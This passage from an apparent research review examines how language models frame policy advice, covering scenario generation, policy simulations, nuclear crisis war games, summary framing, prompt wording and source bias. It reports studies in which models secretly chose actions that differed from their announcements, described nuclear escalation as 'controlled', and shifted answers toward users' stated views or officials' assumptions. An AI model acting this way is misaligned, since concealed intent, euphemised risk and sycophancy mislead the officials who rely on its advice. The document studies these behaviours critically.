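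Models write optimistic futures on at least one subject, since Kozachek's hydrogen examples are all success stories. A handful of examples can't establish a pattern, but these are what we would expect if models reproduce the usual tone of writing on each subject. Public reports tend to present clean energy as a hope, and articles on AI ethics tend to present AI as a danger. A mayor who asks for one scenario about solar power and another about AI in schools may get a cheerful one and a bleak one only because existing writing on the two subjects differs in tone.

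New risks became rare after about 20 runs, and the proportions of social, legal, political and other effects hardly changed from one run to the next. Social effects made up between 42% and 78% of the risks, depending on the product. Environmental effects were almost entirely absent, even when the researchers tried Llama 3.3 and GPT-5. An official who consulted all three models would probably still have missed environmental effects.

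Seven senior specialists reviewed the lists for three of the products and added 19 risks, including electronic waste from discarded toys and the possibility that a child might tell the toy about abuse and the report would never reach a school or the police. They also set aside some of the models' risks because they judged them true of any AI product or too sweeping to blame on the product in question, such as a griefbot causing "a collapse of social cohesion".

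They nonetheless found the lists useful. Several preferred sorting a long list to starting from a blank page, and one found risks that they had never considered in that way. The models' lists also covered some subjects that people missed. When 84 experts and members of the public did the exercise themselves, some with AI help, their lists contained no political or economic risks. A planner who wants both kinds of coverage could have people write their own list before reading the model's, so that its themes don't determine what they consider.

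### Testing a law inside a story

Some researchers go further and use generated scenarios to compare policies. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, tested whether a European transparency rule would reduce the harm that AI does to news and public debate. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers pick a harm from a list of 50, such as sensationalism or job loss. Two of them had helped to draw up the list in an earlier study, from stories written by a varied group of people.
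2. GPT-4 writes a short story about that harm, set in the United States in 2029.
3. The researchers give GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency duties for certain AI systems, and have it rewrite the story as if the law were in force.
4. People read both versions and rate each from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm is, how plausible the story is, how many people the harm could affect, and how far it falls on vulnerable groups in particular.

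The 234 raters lived in the United States, and six of them read each pair of stories. They gave the original stories an average severity of 3.66, and adding the law lowered the average by 0.38. Severity fell clearly for harms to work and politics, but not for harms to education, security or social cohesion.

These figures depend on how well the law works in GPT-4's stories. In one story, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" tag and all readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. The raters therefore judged how much better things would be if the tag worked, but real readers might ignore it. A useful control would be to have the model rewrite the same stories under a law that should make no difference, such as one about the typeface of headlines. If severity fell by a similar amount, the method would mostly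 be measuring the model's tendency to write stories in which laws succeed.

Barnett and colleagues describe the results as perceptions and recommend the method for deciding which policies deserve a proper trial. That use is reasonable, but it still depends on a good list of harms. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only broad themes, its coverage was narrow. Nine in ten stories about well-being included mental harm, and none included physical harm. Naming each harm separately helped, but the researchers accepted its stories for only 39 of the 50 harms. GPT-4 never produced an acceptable story about discrimination, perhaps because its developer had trained it to avoid offensive text, so raters could not judge how serious that harm was.

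The list also contains only harms, so a law that discouraged a useful service would score worse for it only if GPT-4 happened to mention that effect in a story about something else. Stories about people growing tired of the news were rated slightly more severe under the law, which hints at a side effect, perhaps because labels gave readers more to process.

GPT-4 also wrote about some kinds of people more than others. Its stories about work were almost all about journalists, and the victims in its stories about hacking tended to be politicians, celebrities and business people. Journalists are to be expected in stories about the news, but ordinary people get hacked too, and readers may judge a harm differently when the victim is a celebrity. The evidence on geography is weaker because researchers usually choose the setting. Barnett and colleagues specified the United States and Kozachek specified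 Europe, so neither study shows where a model would set the future if the prompt didn't name a place.

### Who sets the weights?

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method from one law to combinations of measures. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, such as news publishers being open about their use of AI. Any measure can be in or out, so there are 2^31 combinations, or just over two billion. The researchers had a program try a few hundred, keep and recombine the better ones, and repeat. It scored each combination as:

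*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*

Here *M* is the reduction in harm, *C* is the cost, and *D* is how strongly members of the public support the measures. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts. The table shows how the average result across three harms changed with the weights.

| Weight on harm, cost and support | Measures chosen | Fall in severity (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
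| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |

A government that cared only about harm would adopt eleven measures, and a government that weighted everything equally would adopt one. The stories and measures are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from values. The table also shows that eleven measures reduced severity by only 0.09 more than three did. Perhaps the extra measures add little, or perhaps a short story contains only so much harm to remove.

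The formula adds up the measures' costs but averages their support, so it favors short lists even when cost and support are weighted equally. Suppose one measure has a cost of 1 and a support score of 20, and the government considers adding another with a cost of 1 and a support score of 18. The total cost doubles to 2 and the average support falls to 19, so the combination looks worse on both counts even though the second measure is low-cost and popular. The researchers sensibly chose an average so that the program wouldn't be rewarded for picking every measure, but this choice means that equal weights aren't neutral.

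The four researchers also scored the cost of each measure from 1 to 3. When the program took cost into account, it excluded any measure that at least one of them thought was legally or technically impossible. This removed labels on AI-generated social media posts, for example, on the grounds that nobody can reliably identify such posts. The researchers suggest that governments use their own panels of experts.

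The researchers used a model to estimate public opinion on severity because human raters would have been too slow and expensive. They tuned instructions for OpenAI's o3-mini until its ratings tracked people's average ratings. On the test stories, the correlation between the two for severity was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. But in the larger of the two sets of human ratings, people barely agreed with one another (the reliability score was 0.07). Matching a model to the average of such ratings hides this disagreement, which may be what a minister most needs to know.

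The new formula also leaves out the 2024 question about vulnerable groups. It scores harm by severity (weighted 0.65) and the number of people affected (weighted 0.35). A harm that falls on a small minority therefore counts for less than an equally severe one that falls on most people. Governments would disagree about whether to accept that, but they could at least see the weights and argue about them.

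Weights can be harder to see in a drafting tool. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small pilot in which a language model played several stakeholders criticising a draft policy, and revised the draft until it suited them better. The resulting strategy against violent crime was more detailed than the model's reply to a simple request. Here the choice of stakeholders acts as the weighting. A draft that has to satisfy a police chief and a shopkeeper will differ from one that also has to satisfy a former prisoner.

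In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that choices like these largely disappear from view once a simulation's results enter the policy process. Later researchers may even treat the results as an established baseline for their own models. Luo and colleagues want the official record to name who commissioned a simulation, who selected its scenarios and who checked it. The paper is an argument rather than a study of cases, but such a record would take little effort to keep, and without one the people affected by a decision can't tell whose judgment to contest.

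### Crisis simulations and tolerance of risk

In a military crisis, the most important hidden value is how much risk a government should run to avoid backing down. Suppose a country can either give up a disputed territory, at a loss of *L*, or stand firm and run a probability *p* of nuclear war, at a loss of *W*. If standing firm succeeds whenever it doesn't lead to war, its expected loss is *p* × *W*. Standing firm is then the better choice only when:

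*p* < *L* / *W*

If nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the territory, the country should stand firm only if the chance of war is below 0.1%. A scenario in which the president stands firm and the enemy retreats makes standing firm look like the natural choice, but leaves out how likely war is and how bad it would be compared with losing the territory.

Two studies from 2024 raised the possibility that models tolerate too much risk. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to its framing.

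Payne, a researcher at King's College London, then ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of rival powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to show which were more extreme. Both sides moved at once, and occasional accidents made an action more violent than the model had chosen.

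| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In the bottom row, Gemini's 7% represents only one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

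In 329 turns of play, the models never chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. An official who asked one of these models for options in a crisis might therefore get options that range from "hold firm" to "strike", with no compromise among them. Payne didn't test that directly, and playing a leader is a different task from advising one.

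Time pressure made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with different crisis stories, so something else in those stories may have contributed. Still, the advice a model gives without a deadline may not show what it will advise under one. *PoliticsBench* also found that models expressed more definite views under pressure, though the direction of those views hardly changed.

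The models' wording could also hide the risk. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an option called "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A minister who read only this description would get a much milder impression than one who read the option's name.

Payne considers these rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. They are, but real leaders have faced few such crises, and no people played these games for comparison. Each game also ended with a winner and a loser, which may have made concessions less attractive than they are in diplomacy. Newer models have since replaced the three that played. The differences between those three are probably more useful to a government than the rates, because its choice of supplier can also affect how risky the model's advice is.

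### Can a vivid scenario make war more likely?

Some scholars of nuclear strategy worry that officials who read such scenarios every day will come to treat them as predictions. They call model-generated futures treated this way "synthetic foresight". A scenario is supposed to help officials imagine a wider range of futures, but when a model adds a percentage and an animated map, it looks like a forecast to officials under stress.

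The argument is that these systems pose three dangers. The first is that repetition makes a remote catastrophe seem normal. If a system keeps generating stories in which a naval patrol leads to a nuclear strike, planners may start to build that escalation into their plans. The second is that the system confidently labels an ambiguous act, such as a troop exercise, as a sign of hostile intent. The third is that each country reacts to its own system's warnings. One side moves its aircraft to safety, the other side's system labels this as preparation for an attack, and the other side's response appears to confirm the first warning.

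Each danger is plausible, but the argument as a whole is theoretical. Its supporters illustrate it with invented crises, and much of their evidence about people comes from other settings, such as studies of pilots and doctors who trusted automated advice too readily. Their explanation for models' aggression is also untested. They suggest that models learn from writing about war, which covers escalation much more than crises that ended quietly because there is less to write about when no war happens. This would explain Payne's results, but the rules of the game Payne used would also explain them.

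Scenarios are also meant to help people imagine disasters. Shell's leaders benefited from having imagined an oil crisis before it came. The worry about synthetic foresight is convincing only if officials stop treating the scenario as one possibility among several, and the little evidence available is mixed. In a Taiwan crisis exercise that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders slowed down to examine the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations rather than trusting them blindly, though delay can also be dangerous in a crisis.

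Holmes and Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, are more hopeful. They think an AI system's detached analysis could help leaders understand how a crisis looks to the other side, and so give them more opportunity to show restraint. A frightened president might not think to ask whether the enemy's troop movements are defensive, but a model's analysis could include that question every time.

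This argument is also theoretical, and Payne's results give it mixed support. In games without deadlines, the models often predicted their opponents' moves quite accurately. But GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, when Claude was doing it deliberately. And before one defeat, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, then predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. However, Payne gave the models a side to fight for, so the games didn't test what Holmes and Wheeler have in mind, a model that helps a leader see the other side's fears.

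Researchers could test both arguments with the same experiment. They could put teams of experienced officials through a simulated crisis and randomly give each team a vivid escalation scenario, an account of the crisis from the enemy's point of view, or a plain list of the facts. If the synthetic foresight argument is right, teams given the escalation scenario should escalate more than teams given only the facts. If Holmes and Wheeler are right, teams given the enemy's point of view should escalate less.

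## What changes when a model condenses documents or answers an official's prompt?

Most government drafting is routine. An official pastes in a long document and asks for the main points, or types a question and copies part of the reply into a briefing. A summary leaves out most of the document, so the model's choice of what to keep can introduce framing. The official's own wording can also introduce it, because the model may repeat that wording in an answer that looks like a separate opinion.

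### What is this law about?

Suppose the flooding city's council is considering a bylaw that bans new building on the flood plain, makes landlords tell tenants about flood risk, and funds training for pump engineers. One summary might present it as a planning law, and another as a law about planning, housing and jobs. Both would be accurate, but someone who read only the first would have no reason to consult tenants.

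Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, looked for differences of this kind in how models read AI policies. They wrote a rubric, or weighted checklist, for each of five aims a policy might serve: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. In the safety rubric, rules on testing AI systems count for 25% and protections for whistleblowers for 10%. A law that earned 80 out of 100 for testing and nothing on the other lines would score 0.25 × 80 = 20 for safety.

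The researchers interviewed 24 experts about the rubrics and collected 91 policies as reference cases. They then gave six commercial models the same rubrics and prompt, which they wrote as a policy analyst might. For comparison, they built their own scoring program. It turns each passage of a law and each line of a rubric into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the two lists are.

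Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms, the maximum score of 100 for antitrust. For industrial policy, Gemini gave it 2.5 and Grok 0. The researchers' program gave it 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini gave the AI provisions of an American defence act 71 for national security and little for anything else, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave them substantial scores for safety, at 46 and 44.

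Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models flatten complex policies, but their own program is a questionable benchmark. It scored the defence act 49 for antitrust, almost as high as the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law. The researchers acknowledge that their method tends to push scores towards the middle and detects whether a law contains language about a topic, not what the law does about it. The differences among the commercial models are better evidence because those models all had the same text and checklist.

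In a shorter article, *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), the same team reports that Grok put more than 70% of its total score on a single aim in nearly two-thirds of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several aims. One example was a Biden-era rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. All three chatbots classed it as a national security document. When given the full checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

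Grok's answer isn't necessarily worse. A minister who wants to know the rule's main purpose could miss it in a long list of minor aims. But an official deciding which departments to consult needs to know about the audits. If an agency changed its model supplier, its summaries could stop mentioning the audits even though nobody had changed the prompt.

The study can't show why the models differ. Carvão and colleagues list training data, tuning, product design, hidden instructions from the developer and ordinary variation between runs as possible causes, and suspect a mixture. They also argue that the pattern is too consistent to come from the wording of the prompt or chance. Consistency across many documents does make chance unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the prompt. Wording that made Grok give narrow answers would do so on every document, and the researchers didn't test other prompts.

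There is also less evidence on some models than the article suggests. The team tested its results on 883 further documents, but its published comparison for these covers only GPT-5.2 and Kimi, a Chinese model. The article groups Kimi with Grok, while the paper groups it with the models that spread their scores.

Rubrics contain value judgments of their own. This rubric has no section for labour rights or the environment, and one of the experts worried that a long checklist would give higher scores to laws that intervene more. Carvão and colleagues don't claim neutrality, and they publish the weights so that others can change them.

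### Four ways to read 63 documents

People also decide what to select when they set up an analysis. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes a study by two Cambridge researchers, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways. In three of them, software did some or all of the reading:

| Method | Labelled passages | Themes |
|---|---|---|
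| A statistical program that finds words which often occur together | None | 14 rough topics |
| A custom GPT-4 chatbot following a written protocol, with analysts building the themes | 713 | 12 |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 | 57, which the researchers reduced to 9 |

In the fourth method, five experts read the documents closely. All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security. The experts also noticed what the documents took for granted, while the models missed important context. That is a serious weakness in a tool that condenses policy papers, because these papers often take their normative assumptions for granted.

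Turobov and Coyle wrote the rules for merging the 57 overlapping themes that the script produced by treating every document separately, so the process was not as automatic as it looked. Leam writes, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". Suppose the flooding city asks residents for their views and a model sorts the replies, as Consult does for the British government. If an analyst merges the tenants' "fear of losing my home" with the owners' worry about "falling house prices" under the heading "housing", readers will no longer see the tenants' worry as a separate one.

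The study shows that somebody has to make these choices, but not how much the results would change if another team made them. It used a GPT-4 model from 2024, and a newer model would probably follow instructions more reliably. An official could ask the newer model to merge the themes, but then the model would be making the choice. Leam recommends that analysts build the themes themselves and that every department keep a written protocol, with a quotation to support each label.

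### When a summary adds a frame

A summary can also change the framing of the facts it keeps. In one BBC example, a human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article said that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". The two summaries may be compatible, but the model's encourages readers to look for someone to blame.

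Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often framing appeared in 15,499 summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC articles. Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning that it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation. A human expert labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, but also found a frame in 16.3% of the summaries the models had voted "not framed".

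The researchers used these two figures to correct the totals. If the models flagged 60 summaries out of 100, the corrected estimate would be:

60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163 = 46.7 + 6.5 ≈ 53 framed summaries

That is about the rate for human summaries of political news. Nearly all the more capable systems, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded it. In health and science, where people framed only 31% of summaries, many of these systems also exceeded the human rate. Extra training on BBC summaries was associated with less framing, which suggests that the examples a model learns from affect how often it frames.

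A framed summary isn't necessarily slanted. Pastorino and Moosavi compared the models' summaries with human summaries rather than with the articles, so a model that faithfully passed on an article's own angle would count as framing the story. They also didn't record the direction of the frames. Among the one-sentence summaries, the framed ones tended to be longer, whereas a tight word limit made models' political answers more one-sided in the *Washington Post*'s test.

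In an earlier study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had still weaker models, including GPT-3.5, summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They classified the tone of each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The tone changed in about 22% of cases. In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions, and fewer than 1% of summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse.

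Alessa and colleagues also found that 4% to 8% of summaries matched the opening third of the text clearly better than the middle third. This matters for letters to government, which often open politely and put the complaint further down. One remedy was to have the model summarise each third separately and then join the results.

Both summary studies are now mainly of historical interest. Pastorino and Moosavi took their summaries from collections published in 2024, and current models may use framing more or less often. Neither study used policy documents. The tests of wording and source labels include much newer models.

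### When the wording changes the answer

Officials seldom ask questions in perfectly neutral words, and each department has its own vocabulary. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences in wording affect a model's answers. They gave ten models questions on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some of the questions were pairs that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants".

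Changing the terms reversed the side that a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Across all ten models, the average gap between the two wordings was 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side whose term was used. The researchers acknowledge that such terms aren't exact synonyms, since "illegal" conveys a point that "undocumented" leaves out, but a department that always uses one of them will put it in every prompt.

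The researchers also gave the models opposing premises, such as that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy grow. This produced a larger gap of 1.14 points, but part of that may come from a tendency to agree. If a model answers "agree", or 4 out of 5, to a statement from each side, the researchers reverse the second score to 2, which creates a two-point gap even though the model gave the same answer both times. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the premises also strongly affected the models' free-text answers.

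Every model with enough data also shifted towards liberal positions when a short biography described the user as liberal, and towards conservative positions when it described the user as conservative. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the views or wishes it infers in the user. The user's stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. An official who mentions which minister a briefing is for may give the model a similar cue.

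Wang and Zhang (2026) report a much larger effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They gave 82 models a voting problem in which everyone must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A is safe. If most people choose B, everybody lives, but if too few do, those who chose B die. The models chose B 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under the other.

Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent. That is almost true of the outcomes they intended, but each wording states only some of those outcomes and leaves the reader to infer the rest:

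| Your choice and the result | First wording (4.3% chose B) | Second wording (68.8% chose B) |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, and most choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A, and most choose B | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B, and most choose A | You die | You die |
| You choose B, and most choose B | Not stated | You survive |
| Exact tie | You survive if you chose A; otherwise not stated | Not stated |

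The promise that anyone who chooses A will survive appears only in the first wording, and the statement that everyone will survive if most people choose B appears only in the second. This makes the test closer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing. A cleaner test would state every outcome in both versions and change only the order or the tone.

The result still matters because officials' prompts are incomplete in this way. One prompt might mention that leaving the river alone costs nothing this year, and another that a higher embankment would protect everyone on the riverside. Both points could be true, but each prompt omits the other's point, so the model has to supply it.

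Models that reasoned before answering were less affected by the change in wording. With visible reasoning, models chose B in 0.3% of answers to the first wording and 25% of answers to the second. Without it, the figures were 5% and 81%. Wang and Zhang treat this comparison as exploratory, and the answers with reasoning may have come from stronger models. The effect also varied widely between model families. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the change in DeepSeek's was small enough to be chance.

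### Can developers make models steadier?

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to correct this sensitivity. They first rewrote moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas in wording that favoured the option a model had previously rejected. The value-laden wording changed 36% to 47% of three small models' decisions, while plain paraphrases changed 18% to 22%, so the values in the wording account for only part of the effect. Some of the rewording also casts doubt on the claim that the facts stayed the same. For example, a social media post with "harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate".

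Their correction has three parts. An instruction tells the model to step back from the presentation and let its core values guide it. The researchers then adjust the model's internal numbers while it reads, pushing them in a direction that represents the model's own account of its values. Finally, they remove the directions that respond most to urgency and vivid detail. The table shows the share of decisions that changed under all the types of wording they tested:

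| Model | No correction | Told to be objective | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Asking for objectivity, as a careful official might, made all three models' answers less stable. With two options, random answers would change about 50% of the time, so the request may have left these small models close to guessing. Larger models might respond better to the request.

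The correction makes a model's answers more consistent, but not always better. On one set of dilemmas, it reduced Mistral's accuracy under value-laden wording by 19 percentage points, to 42%, while it raised Qwen's by 17 points when the wording stressed short-term or long-term consequences. Because the correction holds a model to its own values, a government that used it would get advice that depended less on how an official phrased the question and more on the values the developer had trained into the model. Users of commercial chatbots can't apply the correction, because they can't adjust a model's internal numbers.

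### The same argument from a different source

Officials also tell models where a text came from. This can change a rating, as in Chupilkin's test, where proposals scored lower with Russian support. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. Four older models rated their agreement with 4,800 short texts under ten conditions, such as when the text had no stated source or was attributed to a named AI model or a person of a given nationality.

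When the texts had no stated source, average agreement was above 90%. It fell in all four models when the texts were attributed to "a person from China". The fall was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international relations. DeepSeek rated one text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position, so the rating reflected whether the argument fitted the speaker rather than the argument itself.

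AlgorithmWatch found the same pattern in a test closer to an official's work. Marsh reports that a model rated an argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economics institute at a Swiss university, but only 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's response described the foundation's support as "highly implausible". Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it convinces a natural opponent.

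Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, explains how the tests behind some of AlgorithmWatch's examples led to a stricter one. The earlier tests usually showed a model the same text under several names in one conversation, so each rating could influence the next. Loi's new test used separate requests and registered its design in advance. These are the average ratings from GPT-6 Sol for two arguments about American AI policy:

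| Argument | From CODEPINK, an anti-war group | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The gap appears only when CODEPINK, an anti-war group, makes a national security argument, so the match between source and content seems to matter. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings. Loi included no unlabelled version, so it is unclear from the test whether one name lowered the rating or the other raised it. Claude Sonnet 5 also showed effects of this kind on some German and Swiss topics, whereas the much older GPT-4o showed little. Newer models are therefore not always less sensitive to source labels.

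Loi thinks models should take sources into account. If a developer admits that its own building site floods, the admission is good evidence because it costs the developer money. But an engineer's calculation that anyone can check deserves the same rating whoever signs it. Doubts about the speaker shouldn't lower the score for the reasoning. An official could ask the model to judge separately how far to trust the source and how strong the argument is.

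### How an official's assumption returns as advice

The most worrying of AlgorithmWatch's April 2026 tests concerned what "the evidence" supports. In the prompt, an imaginary policy analyst asked for replies to two emails about a parliamentary hearing. In one, the office of Saskia Esken, of Germany's centre-left SPD, worried that weak AI rules would entrench powerful companies. In the other, the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, worried that sweeping rules would burden business and favour companies with large legal departments. Both offices asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty.

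The model rated the evidence as better support for strong regulation in its reply to Esken's office and for caution in its reply to Merz's office. It labelled its confidence "medium" both times.

Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the test can't establish that because the emails also contained opposite arguments and the prompt told the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". Swapping the two names without changing anything else in the emails would show how much the names matter. Marsh also reports that similar changes had no effect in other cases, so these tests show that a reversal can happen but not how often. Still, a real request from a minister's office could easily include the politician's name, arguments for one side and an instruction to be as helpful as possible to the recipient.

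In the flooding city, an official who already favours the embankment might type, "Summarise the evidence for protecting riverside families with a higher embankment." The model answers the question as asked, and the official copies "The evidence supports raising the embankment" into the briefing without including the prompt. The mayor now believes that the official and the model reached the same view separately, when its answer partly repeated the official's own view.

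A little arithmetic shows how much this can mislead. Suppose that, after hearing the official, the mayor thinks there is a 60% chance that the embankment is the best option, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An independent adviser would recommend it 75% of the time if it is the best option and 25% of the time if it isn't. The adviser's agreement should therefore multiply the odds by 75/25 = 3:

1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or a probability of about 82%

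If the model always agrees with the prompt, it will agree just as often when the official is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability should stay at 60%. If the model echoes the prompt half the time and otherwise judges as well as the independent adviser, it will agree 87.5% of the time when the official is right and 62.5% when the official is wrong. The odds then rise to 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, or about 68%. A mayor who mistakes this model for an independent adviser will be far too confident. (These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how often models echo real officials.)

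A model can also repeat an assumption from its own earlier work, for instance when an official pastes in a draft and adds, "This was your recommendation. Is it sound?" In a test with moral dilemmas, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models committed to a judgment far more often when the prompt presented it as their own. The effect depended on the word "your". It was large in older models but much weaker in five newer ones, so this problem may matter less in future.

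Three departments that start from the same prompt template may get similar answers, which a minister could mistake for a consensus. Marsh notes that official guidance often recommends adding context such as the minister's name, which may make the problem worse. Marsh supports the advice, already in German federal guidelines, to try several prompts for the same task. Officials could also keep the prompt with the draft, because a senior official who sees only the finished briefing can check its figures but can't tell whether the prompt assumed the conclusion.

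## Does framing change what decision-makers choose?

Elected politicians are about as sensitive to framing as other people. The evidence on AI advice is more mixed. Chatbots can shift people's opinions a good deal in a conversation about a policy, but hardly at all through passing remarks in conversations about something else. Nobody appears to have tested how real policymakers respond to model-written drafts that differ in framing.

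### Politicians and the disease problem

Most framing experiments use students or members of the public. To test whether politicians differ, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the disease problem to 154 serving politicians and 1,557 citizens of Belgium, Canada and Israel. One programme would certainly save 200 of 600 people, and the other was a gamble on saving all of them. The table shows the estimated share who chose the gamble, from the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

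| Group | Outcomes described as lives saved | Outcomes described as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All politicians (154) | 41% | 80% |
| All citizens (1,557) | 36% | 71% |
| Belgian politicians (82) | 41% | 83% |
| Canadian politicians (43) | 34% | 79% |
| Israeli politicians (29) | 53% | 69% |

The change of wording shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, a difference too small to show that politicians are more sensitive. With only 29 Israeli politicians, the gap in Israel could be chance. But politicians clearly responded to the wording, which gives little support to the idea that people who make risky decisions for a living are unaffected by it. A minister may be more willing to gamble on an untested flood barrier if a briefing says that the old embankment "will leave 1,000 homes to flood" rather than that it "will keep 9,000 dry".

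In another task, 377 politicians chose between two economic plans. One offered 3% growth with a 3% deficit, and the other 5% growth with a 5% deficit. The researchers picked one at random and presented it as the status quo. 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose whichever plan had that label. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do, but the three-point gap is well within the margin of error.

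The status quo label itself has a much larger effect, moving support for the same plan by 35 points. When the low-growth plan was labelled the status quo, 69% of politicians chose it. When the high-growth plan had that label, 34% chose the low-growth plan and 66% chose the high-growth plan.

Drafters often have some choice in what they call the status quo. Suppose the flooding city has repaired and slightly raised its embankment every ten years. A model could truthfully describe adding another metre as a continuation of current policy or as a new project. If ministers behave like the politicians in this experiment, that wording could affect their decision more than most of the numbers in the briefing.

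The researchers also described a $500 million loan programme that had returned less than officials had projected. The officials now wanted another $100 million, which they projected would recover everything. 84% of politicians voted for the extension, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues see this as reluctance to abandon a failing investment. But politicians were no more likely to vote for it when the shortfall was $200 million (81%) than when it was $50 million (86%), so they may have trusted the officials' new projection more than citizens did. That explanation would be more worrying here, because a language model may now be drafting such projections.

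Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States, and again the wording changed their choices. Some of the politicians read a version stressing that the decision was public and could affect them at the next election. This made them take more risks, but only if they wanted to run again.

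In the three-country study, a similar reminder had no clear effect. About 60% of politicians gambled when accountability was low and 54% when it was high. Neither result shows whether scrutiny makes politicians less sensitive to wording, because both concern how much risk politicians take.

### Do experts see through the wording?

Ministers read the evidence with officials who know more about the subject. In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) tested whether such expertise reduces the effect of framing. They gave students and professionals three hypothetical decisions about European economic policy, each between an option with a certain outcome and a gamble. They measured expertise by education and work experience, the criteria that governments use to recruit officials.

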